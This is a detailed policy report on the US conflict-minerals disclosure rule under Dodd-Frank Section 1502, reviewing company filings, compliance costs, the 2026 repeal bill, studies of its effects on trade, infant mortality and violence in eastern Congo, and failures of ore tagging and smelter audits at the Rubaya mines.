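After their country-of-origin inquiries in 2023, 47% of companies reported that their metals may have come from Congo or its neighbours. Another 15% reported that their metals did not come from there, and 1% that all their metals came from scrap. A further 33% reported that they could not tell. The rest gave no clear answer.

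Of the companies that went on to do due diligence, 62% could not tell where their metals came from, nearly twice the share after the first inquiry. None concluded that its metals came from outside the region. The two shares can both be right, because the first inquiry only has to establish whether there is reason to suspect that the metals came from the region, while due diligence is supposed to establish where they came from.

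The data companies work with are poor. About 95% of companies survey their suppliers, nearly always with an industry questionnaire called the Conflict Minerals Reporting Template. Some suppliers answer for everything they make, whether or not the customer buys it, so a company's list can include smelters that supplied none of its metal. Some distributors refuse to answer because they are not manufacturers. About 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers, and 42% of those that ran a survey said some suppliers had not responded.

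In a 2015 filing, Powell reported using an outside firm, Assent, to collect the questionnaires and train suppliers to complete them. Powell's own purchasing staff emailed and phoned suppliers that had not responded after three months. The company learned that its supply chain included certified smelters that buy from the region, but this did not establish where any particular piece of metal came from.

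The results have not improved much with practice. In GAO's sample of 2022 filings, 51% of companies reached a preliminary view on the origin of their minerals, and 53% of those that did due diligence could not determine the origin. Both figures were higher a year later, which suggests that companies got better at forming a preliminary view but worse at confirming it. These changes could be chance, because each estimate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The rise since 2015 in the share of companies reaching a preliminary view is statistically significant.

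Jeff Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Utah, concluded in 2016 that the filings "do not contain sufficient information" about supply chains for the law to work as intended. He blamed the original law, the SEC's rules and the companies' own efforts. He was judging the early filings, but his conclusion still holds because the rule still allows companies to report every year that they could not determine the origin of their minerals.

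### Signs of a change in conduct

The filings were more useful to people studying the industry than to anyone judging a single product. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin (2025), in *Supply Chain Due Diligence*, count 1,041 smelters that companies identified in the first years of reporting, 812 of them outside the United States and the European Union. This is a gain even if no shopper noticed, because nobody can audit or put pressure on a plant without knowing that it exists. The count depends on the method, though. Baik and colleagues matched the names in company filings to an industry database and found 301 distinct smelters.

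Companies also reported using more certified smelters, as a share of those they named. Baik and colleagues checked how many of the named smelters had certificates from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, which runs the largest audit programme. In the average company's filing, the certified share rose every year, from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. A later section covers how much a certificate is worth.

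Smelters were getting certified during this period, so a company could have kept all its suppliers and still reported a higher share. In the researchers' smelter data, 64 of 201 plants had certificates in 2014 and 174 of 289 had them in 2018. The big change in what companies reported therefore does not mean that they replaced nearly 40% of their smelters. Certification would still be a change in conduct by the smelters, which had to pass an audit.

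It is also unclear how typical these companies are. Only 224 filers listed their smelters in 2014 and 512 in 2018, still fewer than half of all filers. Companies with embarrassing smelters have an obvious reason not to publish a list. But the companies that published lists in the first year were probably the more motivated ones, and if so, the true improvement may be larger than the measured one.

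Baik and colleagues tested whether public attention drove the change by comparing downloads of a company's filing with its sourcing two years later. They used a two-year gap because a 2014 filing could affect purchases in 2015, which the company would report in 2016. They excluded downloads by robots and adjusted for the company's size, finances and industry. An extra 100 downloads a year was associated with a certified share 1.2 percentage points higher and a 4.5% higher likelihood that the company reported suspending or dropping risky smelters after attempts to fix the problem had failed.

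These results fit the reputational theory, but the effect on the certified share is small. A hundred extra downloads, more than the average filing received in a year, was associated with an increase of only 1.2 points, while the share rose 37 points in four years. Downloads undercount attention, because people also learn about companies from their websites and from campaign groups. The results also don't establish that attention caused cleaner sourcing, because the researchers compared different companies within an industry. A brand that campaigners had targeted for years might have had both more downloads and cleaner sourcing for that reason.

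The evidence on smelters is stronger because it compares each smelter before and after certification. Once a smelter was certified, about 23 more companies named it in their filings, after adjusting for other changes in the smelter's country that year. This suggests that certification brings in business, which gives smelters a reason to submit to an audit. However, the measure counts how many companies named a smelter, not how much metal it supplied to them. The average company's list has 170 smelters, some of which may have supplied it with nothing.

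The incentive may be weakening. Industry sources told GAO that some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers are not subject to the SEC rule. One source thought the brands were also pushing less.

All this is decent evidence that the rule changed conduct among companies and smelters between 2014 and 2018. It is weaker evidence that the rule worked in the way Congress intended, because big customers that demanded a certificate from every supplier could have produced most of the same results without anyone in the public reading a filing.

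### What compliance cost

Opponents of the rule call its cost extraordinary and defenders call it manageable, though both sides are largely using the same numbers. The highest figure in current use appears in a June 2026 letter to the President from the two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who cite an estimate from a 2015 newspaper article. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin give their own estimate and the SEC's.

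| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, early years | $429,000–657,000 per company | Mostly setting up systems to trace minerals |
| SEC, later years | $34,000–101,000 per company a year | Keeping the systems running and reporting |
| Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin | €30,000–70,000 per company a year | Internal compliance costs |
| House Financial Services Committee | $709 million and six million staff hours | All companies together |

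The $709 million looks far larger than the other estimates because it is a total. Divided among the 1,321 companies that filed in 2014, it comes to about $537,000 and 4,500 hours of work each, in the middle of the SEC's range for the early years. This check is rough because the letter does not specify how many companies or years the total covers, but it suggests that the estimates agree fairly well. The main difference is between the cost of starting to comply and the cost of continuing. A 2015 figure consists almost entirely of start-up costs, so it is a poor guide to what companies would save if the rule were repealed now.

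The cost also depends on the company. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin found no increase in costs among low-risk companies that could use simplified reporting, and the highest costs among companies closest to the mines.

Even the starting cost was small for big companies. The companies subject to the rule had worldwide sales of more than $9 trillion in 2010, so $709 million is less than 0.01% of one year's sales. Half a million dollars matters more to a small listed manufacturer. These figures exclude the income that miners lost when buyers left the region. That loss, discussed in the next section, may well be the largest cost of all.

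### The attempt at repeal

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced H.R. 7085, a bill to abolish the rule, on 15 January 2026. The committee approved it a week later by 30 votes to 24. The amended bill, *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to repeal certain disclosure requirements* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would delete Section 1502 and the part of securities law it created, without replacing either.

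On 19 March 2026, the committee sent the bill to the full House, which placed it on the Union Calendar, a list of bills awaiting debate. The legislation trackers wtfvote.us and LegiScan (*Bill Texts*) still showed this as the latest action in June. *U.S. Congress* (2026), a CDX regulatory news item also dated 19 March, appears to be mistaken in stating that the House passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

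On 2 June, Huizenga and French Hill, the committee's chairman, asked President Trump to end the rule without waiting for Congress. The law gives the President two ways to act, one of which is to terminate the disclosure requirements once he finds that armed groups are no longer directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. Hill and Huizenga suggest that the 2025 peace process between Congo and Rwanda may provide a basis for this. It would be hard to make that finding honestly while M23 controls Rubaya.

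The other way is to revise or waive the requirements on the grounds that doing so is in the national security interest of the United States. This test is much easier to meet, which probably explains why so much of the letter is about China. Hill and Huizenga argue that the rule has driven American and allied companies out of Central Africa and left the region's minerals to Chinese companies. They quote a Rwandan minister who told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market rather than a conflict-free one.

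The letter also argues that the filings do not reliably show whether minerals finance armed groups. This is consistent with the claim that the rule drove companies away. A company may leave the region because it fears what it might have to report, and its filing will then be as uninformative as the others.

Hill and Huizenga's argument is weaker when they quote Schwartz in support of repeal. If the filings fail because of flaws in the law, the SEC's rules and the companies' efforts, Congress could fix those flaws instead of repealing the law, for example by requiring every filer to name its smelters. The letter mentions revision as an alternative, but only to cover fewer companies or require less from them.

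Repeal would end the public filings, which gave researchers the names of a thousand smelters and most of their evidence on whether companies had changed. Supplier questionnaires would probably continue for a while, because large customers want the answers for their own reasons and European rules would remain.

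## What happened to trade and violence in eastern Congo

Section 1502 began to affect eastern Congo almost four years before any company had to file a report under it. Buyers left the region, the Congolese government banned artisanal mining for six months, and miners lost much of their income. Most economists who have studied the violence since then found either no reduction or an increase, mainly around gold mines. One team found a large fall in conflict near mines, but it measured from a later date and looked mostly at a different kind of mine.

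### The law, the ban and the boycott

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, and people in eastern Congo came to call its Section 1502 "Obama's Law". The SEC took two more years to write its rule. Until then, companies did not know what they would have to prove about a bag of ore, so the easiest way to prepare was to buy no ore from the region.

In September 2010 President Joseph Kabila banned artisanal mining in North Kivu, South Kivu and Maniema, with the stated aim of weeding out "mafia groups". A week later the mines minister said that the ban covered only tin, tantalum and tungsten, but many people remained unsure whether it also covered gold. Official tin exports from North Kivu fell to zero.

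Kabila lifted the ban on 10 March 2011. By then, the big electronics companies had decided to boycott smelters that had not proven their minerals were conflict-free, starting on 1 April. Exporters shipped out their stockpiles in the three weeks between, according to *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2014), a draft of the first rigorous statistical study of the law's effect on violence. Some Chinese companies kept buying after April, at up to 80% below world prices.

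This hurt many people. By rough estimates, 710,000 to 860,000 artisanal miners worked in the five eastern provinces in 2007, and their spending supported many others. Bloem's *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating 'Conflict Minerals' in Africa's Great Lakes Region* reports that the number of workers at the mines the law targeted fell by about half. Researchers also found from satellite images that forest clearing slowed around 3T mines in the affected zone, but not around gold mines or around 3T mines elsewhere. The images are useful because official export figures leave out smuggled ore, while forest clearing is visible even where ore is smuggled.

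Stoop and colleagues cite the researcher Sara Geenen, who reported more thefts, robberies, armed attacks and murders during the ban and blamed rising unemployment.

### How economists isolate the law's effect

Violence in eastern Congo rises and falls for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after July 2010 proves little about the law's effect. Economists therefore use difference-in-differences. Suppose battles rise from 10 a month to 16 in the territories the law affected, and from 8 to 11 in territories it hardly affected. Three of the six additional battles in the affected territories would probably have happened anyway, because the other territories also had three more. The method attributes the remaining three to the law.

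This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the law. The studies of eastern Congo mostly pass this check.

The method also understates the damage if the law pushes a militia from an affected territory into an unaffected one, because violence then rises in the comparison group.

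Some researchers add another comparison, for example between minerals the law covers and minerals it does not. Economists call this a triple difference.

### Exports and the detour through legal havens

*No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2025) uses a triple difference, comparing tin, tantalum and tungsten (3T) with other minerals, Congo and its nine covered neighbours with other producers, and trade before the law with trade after it. It estimates that the ten countries' 3T exports fell by 76.5%, about as much as if the rest of the world had raised its tariffs on those exports by 25%. Exports from other producers of the same minerals rose by 22%.

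Tin and tungsten were easy to replace because the ten countries had produced only about 3% to 4% of the world's supply. Tantalum was harder to replace because those countries had produced 34% of the world's supply between 2006 and 2009.

Some of the ore passed through what Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens, places whose laws make it hard to find out who is buying from whom. A trader could sell Congolese ore to a company in a legal haven, which then exported it to a country where American companies' suppliers have their smelters. This route was most common for exporters near the Kivus, the most violent area. In the January 2026 revision of the paper, Moreau-Kastler attributes 18% of the fall in exports to this kind of avoidance. The 24% that sometimes appears instead is an outdated estimate of the same share, from the September 2025 version. The policy note based on that version also wrongly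 describes it as a quarter of all the regulated trade.

The law banned nothing, but the fall in trade was still very large, even allowing for the detour. Companies clearly changed their conduct, although most did so by leaving the region rather than checking their suppliers.

The price of 3T minerals in the region fell by 16.45%, and would have fallen about 2.5 percentage points further if every importer had complied. The loophole therefore protected some of the income of both miners and armed groups. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin say it is unclear which of the two lost more.

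### Infant deaths near the mines

Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, looked for effects of lost income on infants. They used a 2013–14 health survey in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths. They counted a village as affected if it was inside the zone the law targeted and within 20 kilometres of a 3T mine. They compared these villages with villages near 3T mines outside the zone, and with villages inside the zone but farther from any 3T mine.

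Before the law, 60 of every 1,000 infants in the affected villages died before their first birthday. The researchers estimate that the law raised this to 146, an increase of 143%.

World tin prices were high between 2010 and 2012, and infant deaths fell near the 3T mines outside the zone, where miners could still sell at those prices. Part of the 143% increase is the loss of a similar improvement inside the zone. Counting that loss as harm is reasonable, but it is easy to miss that the figure includes it. Infant deaths near the 3T mines inside the zone rose by about 43% when compared only with other villages there.

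Lost income is the most likely cause of the increase in deaths. The boycott made mothers in the affected villages about 18 percentage points less likely to sleep under a bed net, which protects against malaria. They also seem to have received less care during pregnancy. Near gold mines, where work continued, the researchers found no increase in deaths.

Fighting explains very little of the increase in infant deaths. The researchers calculate that to make up for the extra deaths, the law would have had to prevent 116 violent events near an infant's village during the infant's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the study lived near that many. Deaths also rose around 3T mines where no armed group had been present before the law, so the boycott harmed people whose ore had not been financing armed groups.

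The main weaknesses are that only 23 villages were in the affected group and that the survey shifts each village's recorded location by up to 10 kilometres to protect privacy. The result holds under several checks, but the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The 143% figure is also easy to attribute to the wrong paper. It comes from the infant study, where the 86 extra deaths are 143% of 60, and Parker and colleagues repeat it in the journal version. But Stoop and colleagues quote Parker and Vadheim as finding that the law raised the probability of looting by "at least 143%". The match appears to be a coincidence. When Stoop and colleagues reran the looting analysis with the same mines and years, they got 127%.

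### Why cutting off militias' income might cause violence

The law probably reduced what armed groups earned from tin, tantalum and tungsten. Campaign groups claimed that armed groups' profits from these metals were down 65% two years after the law, and Parker, Foltz and Elsea, who are very critical of the law, accept that militias' revenue from the metals seems to have fallen. Lower revenue is a reason to expect less fighting.

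Parker and Vadheim (2017) explain why the opposite could happen. They borrow the idea of a "stationary bandit" from the economist Mancur Olson. A militia that expects to stay at a mine can tax it every week. At one site, for example, 12 soldiers charged each person 500 to 1,000 Congolese francs to enter. Such a group has a selfish reason to keep the miners alive and working, and to keep other robbers away.

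If the price of tin ore at the mine collapses, next month's taxes will be worth much less, so the militia will have less reason to protect the people who pay them. It can rob nearby villages instead, or attack another group and take over a gold mine.

Gold was attractive because the boycott hardly affected it. About 98% of the gold from eastern Congo left through unofficial channels both before and after the law.

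This theory predicts more looting of civilians around 3T mines and more battles between armed groups around gold mines. Unemployed miners probably also joined militias or turned to crime because they had less to lose, but Parker and Vadheim argue that this does not explain the pattern they found. In their 2014 draft, which covers 2008 to 2011, most of the extra violence was against civilians, and battles increased only in gold territories.

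The argument has the uncomfortable implication that some militias were providing a kind of security. These militias still extorted money from miners, and a group that protects one community may attack another. The argument assumes only that a militia behaves less badly when it has a steady income than when it has just lost one.

### Looting and battles after 2010

The published version of Parker and Vadheim's study uses data on 659 mines and covers 2004 to 2012. It compares territories affected by the law with others in eastern Congo, and finds that looting increased and battles shifted towards gold areas. The data cover only two years under the law, though, which is a short time to judge it, and militias that lose money might eventually run out of weapons and recruits.

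Stoop and colleagues tested this by extending the data to 2015 and using a much better list of 2,282 mines, including many that surveyors had not reached earlier because of poor roads or insecurity. They counted 27 of eastern Congo's 70 territories as affected because these were either in the provinces under Kabila's ban or on the US State Department's map of conflict mines.

The reported increases were concentrated in gold territories. The results below are for an affected territory with the average number of gold mines, about 47.

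| Type of event | Chance in a given month before the law | Estimated increase | Implied chance after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle between armed groups | 12.7% | 44% | about 18% |
| Looting | 3.7% | 51% | about 6% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 28% | about 15% |

Battles and looting more than doubled in the quarter of territories with the most gold mines, but neither increased significantly in territories with no gold mines. There was also weak evidence that looting fell as the number of 3T mines rose, which suggests that the early wave of looting around these mines had passed by 2015.

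Both studies compare territories that are close to one another, so they could miss violence that spread from one to the next. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) avoids this problem by comparing Congo with African countries that the law does not cover. Before the law, an average Congolese district had a violent event in one month out of seven. Bloem estimates that the law roughly doubled this rate between July 2010 and 2016.

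This is the largest estimate, and it deserves some caution because Congo is the only country in the affected group. The estimate therefore includes the effects of anything else that went wrong in Congo alone after 2010. Bloem partly addresses this by repeating the analysis as if the law had applied to each of the other countries in turn, and Congo's result still stands out. However, Bloem found no effect when analyzing Congo and the other covered countries together.

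### Separating the ban from the law

Kabila's ban began less than two months after Obama signed the law, and 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues count as affected were in the provinces under the ban. The studies therefore cannot separate the effects of the law from those of the ban by comparing places.

Timing is more helpful for separating the effects of the ban from those of the buyers' boycott. The ban ended in March 2011, yet Stoop and colleagues found more violence in gold territories through 2015. Parker, Foltz and Elsea still found a large increase in infant deaths when they left out children born in 2010, many of whom had spent part of their first year under the ban. The estimated fall in exports also covers nine other countries, where Kabila's ban did not apply, although the estimate does not separate them from Congo. This evidence suggests that the boycott was the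 more lasting cause. It does not rule out lasting damage from the ban, since a mine that closes for six months may lose its customers permanently.

It is also unclear whether the law caused the ban. Laura Seay, a critic of the law, thinks neither the ban nor the smelters' withdrawal would have happened without it. Geenen suspects the government had its own reasons. Many artisanal miners had no permits, some were working on land that belonged to industrial companies, and the ban was a chance to remove them. Both could be true if Kabila used American pressure as an excuse for something the government already wanted to do. The estimates in these studies are best understood as the combined effect of the law, the ban and the boycott.

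### The study that found less conflict

Baik and colleagues found a much more favourable result. They divided Africa into about 10,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across. For 2010 to 2019, they compared squares with and without industrial mines, both in countries the law covers and in countries it does not. After companies began filing reports in 2014, conflict in the mining areas of the covered countries fell by about 35% relative to other areas. The fall was larger in undemocratic countries. Conflict also became less sensitive to mineral prices, as one would expect if armed groups were earning less from each price rise.

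In its own analysis of data up to the end of 2022, GAO found no reduction in violence, a finding the SEC disputed. For eight neighbouring countries, GAO built comparisons from other poor countries and found no effect in either direction.

*The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) details what appears to be the same analysis, so it would be wrong to count it as independent confirmation. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the law made violent events 69% more likely and battles 102% more likely. There was no consistent effect in territories with 3T mines. The increase in battles disappears if each territory is allowed its own long-term trend, but the increase in violent events remains.

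### Why the results differ

| Study | Years | Start of the law's effect | Places compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | Territories in eastern Congo | More looting, and battles moved to gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | Territories in eastern Congo | More violence in gold areas |
| Bloem | 2004–2016 | July 2010 | Congo and African countries outside the law | Conflict roughly doubled |
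| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | After 2014 | Mining and other areas across Africa | Conflict about 35% lower |
| GAO and Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | Territories in eastern Congo | No reduction, and more violence in gold areas |

The date chosen for the start of the law's effect probably matters most. Baik and colleagues argue that the law could not have had its real effect until after 2014, because most companies could not determine anything useful in their first filings and the US government had no list of the world's smelters until the end of that year. Rockmore and colleagues reply that mines closed and buyers left in 2010 and 2011, so a study that begins in 2010 has almost no data from before the law took effect. In their data, violence in the affected territories diverges from violence elsewhere after July 2010, with no visible change in 2014.

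Both results could be correct. Suppose an area had 10 violent events a year before the law, 20 during the boycott and 13 once companies began filing. A study comparing the last two periods would report a 35% fall, even though the area was still more violent than before the law. Baik and colleagues' result is evidence that violence fell from its level during the boycott, but it cannot show that the law as a whole reduced conflict.

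Baik and colleagues' main result is for industrial mines, and their data do not identify which mineral each of these mines produces. Armed groups in eastern Congo mostly tax artisanal mines, so the 35% figure does not directly measure the problem Congress wanted to solve.

Baik and colleagues also ran a separate test on artisanal mines in eastern Congo. They found that conflict fell after 2014 in territories with many 3T mines, and found weak evidence that it rose in territories with many gold mines. The gold result agrees with the other studies. The remaining disagreement is about 3T mines, where Rockmore and colleagues find no change.

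Comparing Congo with distant countries avoids fighters crossing into the comparison group, but a new war in one of those countries could make Congo look better than it is. Comparing neighbouring territories within Congo keeps national politics the same, but fighters move easily between them.

Rockmore and colleagues also raise a problem with the data. Nearly all these studies use the same database of violent events. In 2017 a new monitoring project began to supply it with reports from eastern Congo, and the share of events that came only from this project rose from 6% to 38% in a year. Some of the recorded increase in violence is therefore due to better recording. When Rockmore and colleagues removed the events that came only from this project, they still found the effect around gold mines. The problem is less serious for Baik and colleagues' 35% fall, since extra reports from a covered country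 would more likely hide a fall than create one.

### Certified gold mines

In *Can Audits Shift the Battleground?*, however, Chang and Christensen (2024) used newer data on the locations of gold mines and likely gold deposits and found no significant change in conflict around gold mines when the law passed. They think two effects may have cancelled out: lower mineral prices gave militias less reason to protect mines, but the possibility of an inspection gave them more.

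The study found that when inspectors certified individual gold mines as conflict-free, the probability of conflict within 10 kilometres fell by 8.4 percentage points, or 31%, over the next three years. But it rose by 1.9 points between 25 and 50 kilometres away and by 5.1 points between 50 and 75 kilometres. Because these outer rings cover a much larger area, total conflict within 75 kilometres hardly changed.

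The explanation is similar to Parker and Vadheim's. Certified gold can be exported legally at a better price, and once inspectors have visited a mine, they return every year. An armed group that quietly taxes the mine therefore wants it to look peaceful, and because the group has a limited number of fighters, it leaves other mines less protected. An inspector who visited only the certified mine would see real progress there but miss the reduced protection elsewhere.

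Government officials choose which mines to inspect, so they may have picked places that were about to become calmer anyway. Chang and Christensen found that past conflict partly determined which provinces officials chose, but not which mines they chose within those provinces. Officials are also unlikely to have repeatedly picked mines where violence was about to move 50 kilometres away.

### How much of this to believe

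The fall in exports and the loss of work are the best-established results, because trade records, satellite images and surveys of the mines are consistent. Miners bore much of the burden of the changes companies made in response to the law. The increase in infant deaths is the most serious harm measured, but the evidence for it comes from one study of a small number of villages.

There is no good evidence that the law made eastern Congo as a whole safer than it was in early 2010, and this holds in every study with data from before the law. The law probably increased violence around gold mines, but this is less certain than the number of studies suggests. Most of them use the same database of events, versions of the same list of mines and a model based on Parker and Vadheim's, so they could share the same mistakes. The price of gold also more than tripled between 2004 and 2015, which would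 have made gold mines more worth fighting over even without the law. The studies adjust for world prices but lack good data on what miners and militias actually received.

Section 1502 also should not be blamed for most of the violence since then. Fighting in eastern Congo increased steadily from 2017 to 2021. Experts told Rockmore and colleagues that this was partly because armed groups changed alliances and because two especially brutal groups, CODECO and the Allied Democratic Forces, emerged or grew stronger.

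Repealing the law would not necessarily undo the damage either. Bloem found essentially no effect on conflict after the SEC's staff relaxed enforcement in April 2017. Apple, Intel and other companies had said they would keep their policies whatever happened to the law, so little may have changed for miners in North Kivu.

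## Traceability tags and smelter audits at the Rubaya mines

Companies that kept buying ore from Central Africa rely largely on two industry programmes to tell which ore is safe to buy. ITSCI tags bags of ore near the mine, and the Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) audits smelters. A brand that reports a responsible source for its tantalum is often repeating what one of these programmes told its suppliers.

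M23's capture of the Rubaya mines in April 2024 tested both the tagging and smelter audit programmes. Smuggled coltan from Rubaya kept reaching world markets, and the eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan all passed their audits. There is strong evidence that exporters put Rwandan tags on smuggled ore. The evidence against particular smelters is weaker, and some explanations for the failure remain allegations.

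### How tagging works

Under ITSCI, government officials attach a numbered tag to each bag of tin, tantalum or tungsten ore to show which mine it came from. Pact, a non-profit organisation, runs the scheme locally. In a reply to its critics, ITSCI (2026) says it hands out tags every two weeks, based on how much each mine could plausibly produce. It publishes problems as "incidents". After a level 1 incident, the most serious kind, buyers may have to stop trading with the company concerned.

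Rwandan law requires exporters to trace their minerals, so a suspension from ITSCI should put an exporter out of business unless it joins another scheme. The main alternative is Better Mining, which SLR Consulting runs. Better Mining does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds, according to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda’s smuggled coltan?* (2026).

Buyers of the ore have had a large part in running ITSCI. The trading company Traxys and two smelters, including the Malaysia Smelting Corporation, helped create it in 2009. UN investigators had named all three as buyers of conflict minerals. Two trade associations, one for tin and one for tantalum, controlled the scheme through a two-person committee until a separate non-profit took over in May 2026.

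In a press release on allAfrica, Global Witness says industry has "helped to design, finance and run" the due diligence systems.

### How smelter audits work

RMI's audit programme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, examines a smelter's due diligence procedures and trading records. Assessors review hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the plant. Samsung, whose capacitor business buys tantalum, describes the audits as annual. A smelter that passes joins a public list of "conformant" plants. If it later fails, it is removed from the list and probably loses some customers, since Baik and colleagues found that many more companies name a smelter once it has a certificate.

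Under the programme's standard, an audit does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free", but companies use the results as if it did. When Global Witness asked Samsung about a Chinese smelter with suspected links to Rubaya, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and cited the audit. Ulba, a smelter in Kazakhstan, pointed to its place on the list as a sign that its checks were working. In October 2025 the European Union formally recognised the programme under its own minerals law.

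### The findings from South Kivu

Global Witness's first major investigation of ITSCI, published in April 2022, compared the weight of ore that officials had tagged in two parts of South Kivu province with estimates of what the mines there could produce. Its follow-up, *ITSCI is unwilling to address its failures* (2022), gives the figures for the first three months of 2021.

In the Nzibira area, officials attributed almost 83 tonnes of ore to seven approved mines that could have produced only about 16 tonnes, so the other 80% must have come from elsewhere. One mine, Chembeke, had an estimated output of 348 kilograms but tags for 22,825 kilograms. In the Luhago area, officials tagged about 30 tonnes against estimated production of 2 tonnes, so more than 90% came from elsewhere.

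ITSCI denied the allegations. It called the Luhago data wrong and exaggerated, and said its own records showed nothing close to that amount. But the Congolese agency responsible for the tagging gave Global Witness a figure of nearly 25 tonnes, still 12 times the estimated production.

ITSCI replied that around 18 other legitimate mines in the area could account for the difference at Nzibira. This is possible, but the official records attribute all the ore to the seven approved mines. If ITSCI is right, officials were routinely recording the wrong mine, and the tags failed in their basic purpose of identifying the ore's origin, even if all the ore was harmless.

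Global Witness relied on interviews with officials, traders and local people to link the extra ore to armed groups, since the weights are not evidence that it paid for weapons. Those interviewed said that some of the ore came from mines with armed groups or child labour, and UN investigators had reported similar findings. Global Witness also obtained a consultant's report from several years earlier, which confirmed that conflict minerals were entering the Nzibira supply chain and found that ITSCI's agents were covering this up. According to Global Witness, ITSCI left the findings out of its public incident reports. ITSCI denies this, and denies that Pact commissioned the consultant.

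A former Pact manager cited in the same investigation estimated that 90% of the tin, tantalum and tungsten Rwanda exported in ITSCI's first years had been smuggled and fraudulently tagged. This estimate is separate from the 90% figure for Luhago. It rests mainly on one person's knowledge of the mines, and ITSCI disputes some of the production data behind it.

### Rubaya before M23

Tagging at Rubaya was unreliable well before M23 arrived. The company SMB, which had left ITSCI, held one of two adjacent mining concessions there. ITSCI continued to tag ore on the other, which belongs to the company SAKIMA. Between 2017 and 2021, recorded production fell from 800 tonnes to barely 120 on SMB's concession and rose from just over 100 tonnes to 843 on SAKIMA's.

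The miners had not moved when the numbers shifted. A UN source who studied aerial images told Global Witness that well over a thousand people were still working on SMB's land, while several SAKIMA mines were abandoned or had only a few miners. The obvious explanation is that people carried ore from SMB's land to SAKIMA's to get it tagged.

ITSCI attributed SMB's decline largely to the loss of a river that miners had used to wash ore. That explanation is hard to believe because a government mission had counted almost 400 water points on the concession in July 2018.

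### How Congolese ore becomes Rwandan

M23 took the main roads around Rubaya in late 2023, and ITSCI stopped tagging there that December. UN experts estimated that once M23 held the mines as well, more than 120 tonnes of coltan a month went to Rwanda. They also estimated that M23 earned $800,000 a month at Rubaya. *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area* (Banchereau, 2024) reported an earlier UN estimate of $300,000 a month.

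The tonnage is uncertain too. Rolley (2025), in *Congo Rebels Muddy Minerals Market with Illegal Rwanda Exports, Says UN Report*, gives the UN's figure as at least 150 tonnes for all of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 120 tonnes a month. The monthly figure fits better with the UN's later finding, cited by Global Witness, that at least 1,400 tonnes crossed the border within a year of M23's takeover.

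Global Witness spent a year tracing the route of Rubaya's coltan, using customs data and more than 70 interviews. A trader with M23's approval buys coltan in Rubaya and pays tax on it. One trader said the tax was $4 a kilogram to M23 plus $3 to the Rwandan government. The trader shows the tax receipt at roadblocks and at the border. Most of the ore now crosses at Goma, where Global Witness saw Rwandan officials recording coltan from Congo. It then usually goes to Kigali, where exporters often mix it with Rwandan ore.

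Four traders told Global Witness that the smuggled coltan they sold to ITSCI members received ITSCI tags. They and other smugglers described several ways of getting them:

- In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags, although only government officials should do this.
- One smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities, who would bring as many tags as he needed.
- Another received tags at Kibumba, a town on the Congolese side of the border.

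ITSCI denies that officials have unlimited tags and says it has information that other schemes' tags may be available without limit. It also objects that Global Witness has not linked any specific shipment to conflict financing. This objection describes the evidence fairly, since no trader's account identifies a bag by its number.

Other evidence supports these accounts. Seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness concludes that at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. An employee of one, Kanzamin, confirmed the purchases and said the company had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to test ore. Two exporters offered to buy coltan from a researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya and to help with the border crossing. UN experts separately named another exporter, Boss Mining Solution, as a buyer. Its owner told Reuters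 that the company had never bought coltan from Rubaya (*Major Rwandan coltan exporter bought smuggled Congolese minerals, UN report says*).

Rwanda's official coltan exports support the general picture of smuggling, but their biggest jump came before M23 held the mines. Exports rose from 1,305 tonnes in 2022 to 2,070 in 2023 and 2,384 in 2024. Global Witness explains the early jump by pointing out that other armed groups were already raiding Rubaya in 2023 and that smuggling was already high. ITSCI attributes some of the growth to investment in real mines, which is also plausible.

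UN experts accused Rwanda of inflating its production figures to hide smuggled ore. A Rwandan government spokesperson responded that the country's mining sector was regulated and formalised, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*. Rwanda does not publish production by mine, so outsiders cannot check how much of the reported increase is genuine.

### Eight smelters and eight passes

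Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan exports. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. RMI's programme assessed all eight in 2024 and 2025 and found them compliant. All but one of the audits covered at least part of M23's time at Rubaya.

Global Witness believes at least four of these smelters probably processed coltan linked to the conflict. The case against Ulba is the best documented. Ulba confirms that it bought coltan from East Rise Corporation, a Hong Kong trader that the US Treasury sanctioned in August 2025 for trading conflict minerals. It denies that its coltan was linked to conflict and says it stopped buying from the region in May 2024. If it did, most of its purchases came before M23 controlled the mines but after other armed groups had begun raiding them.

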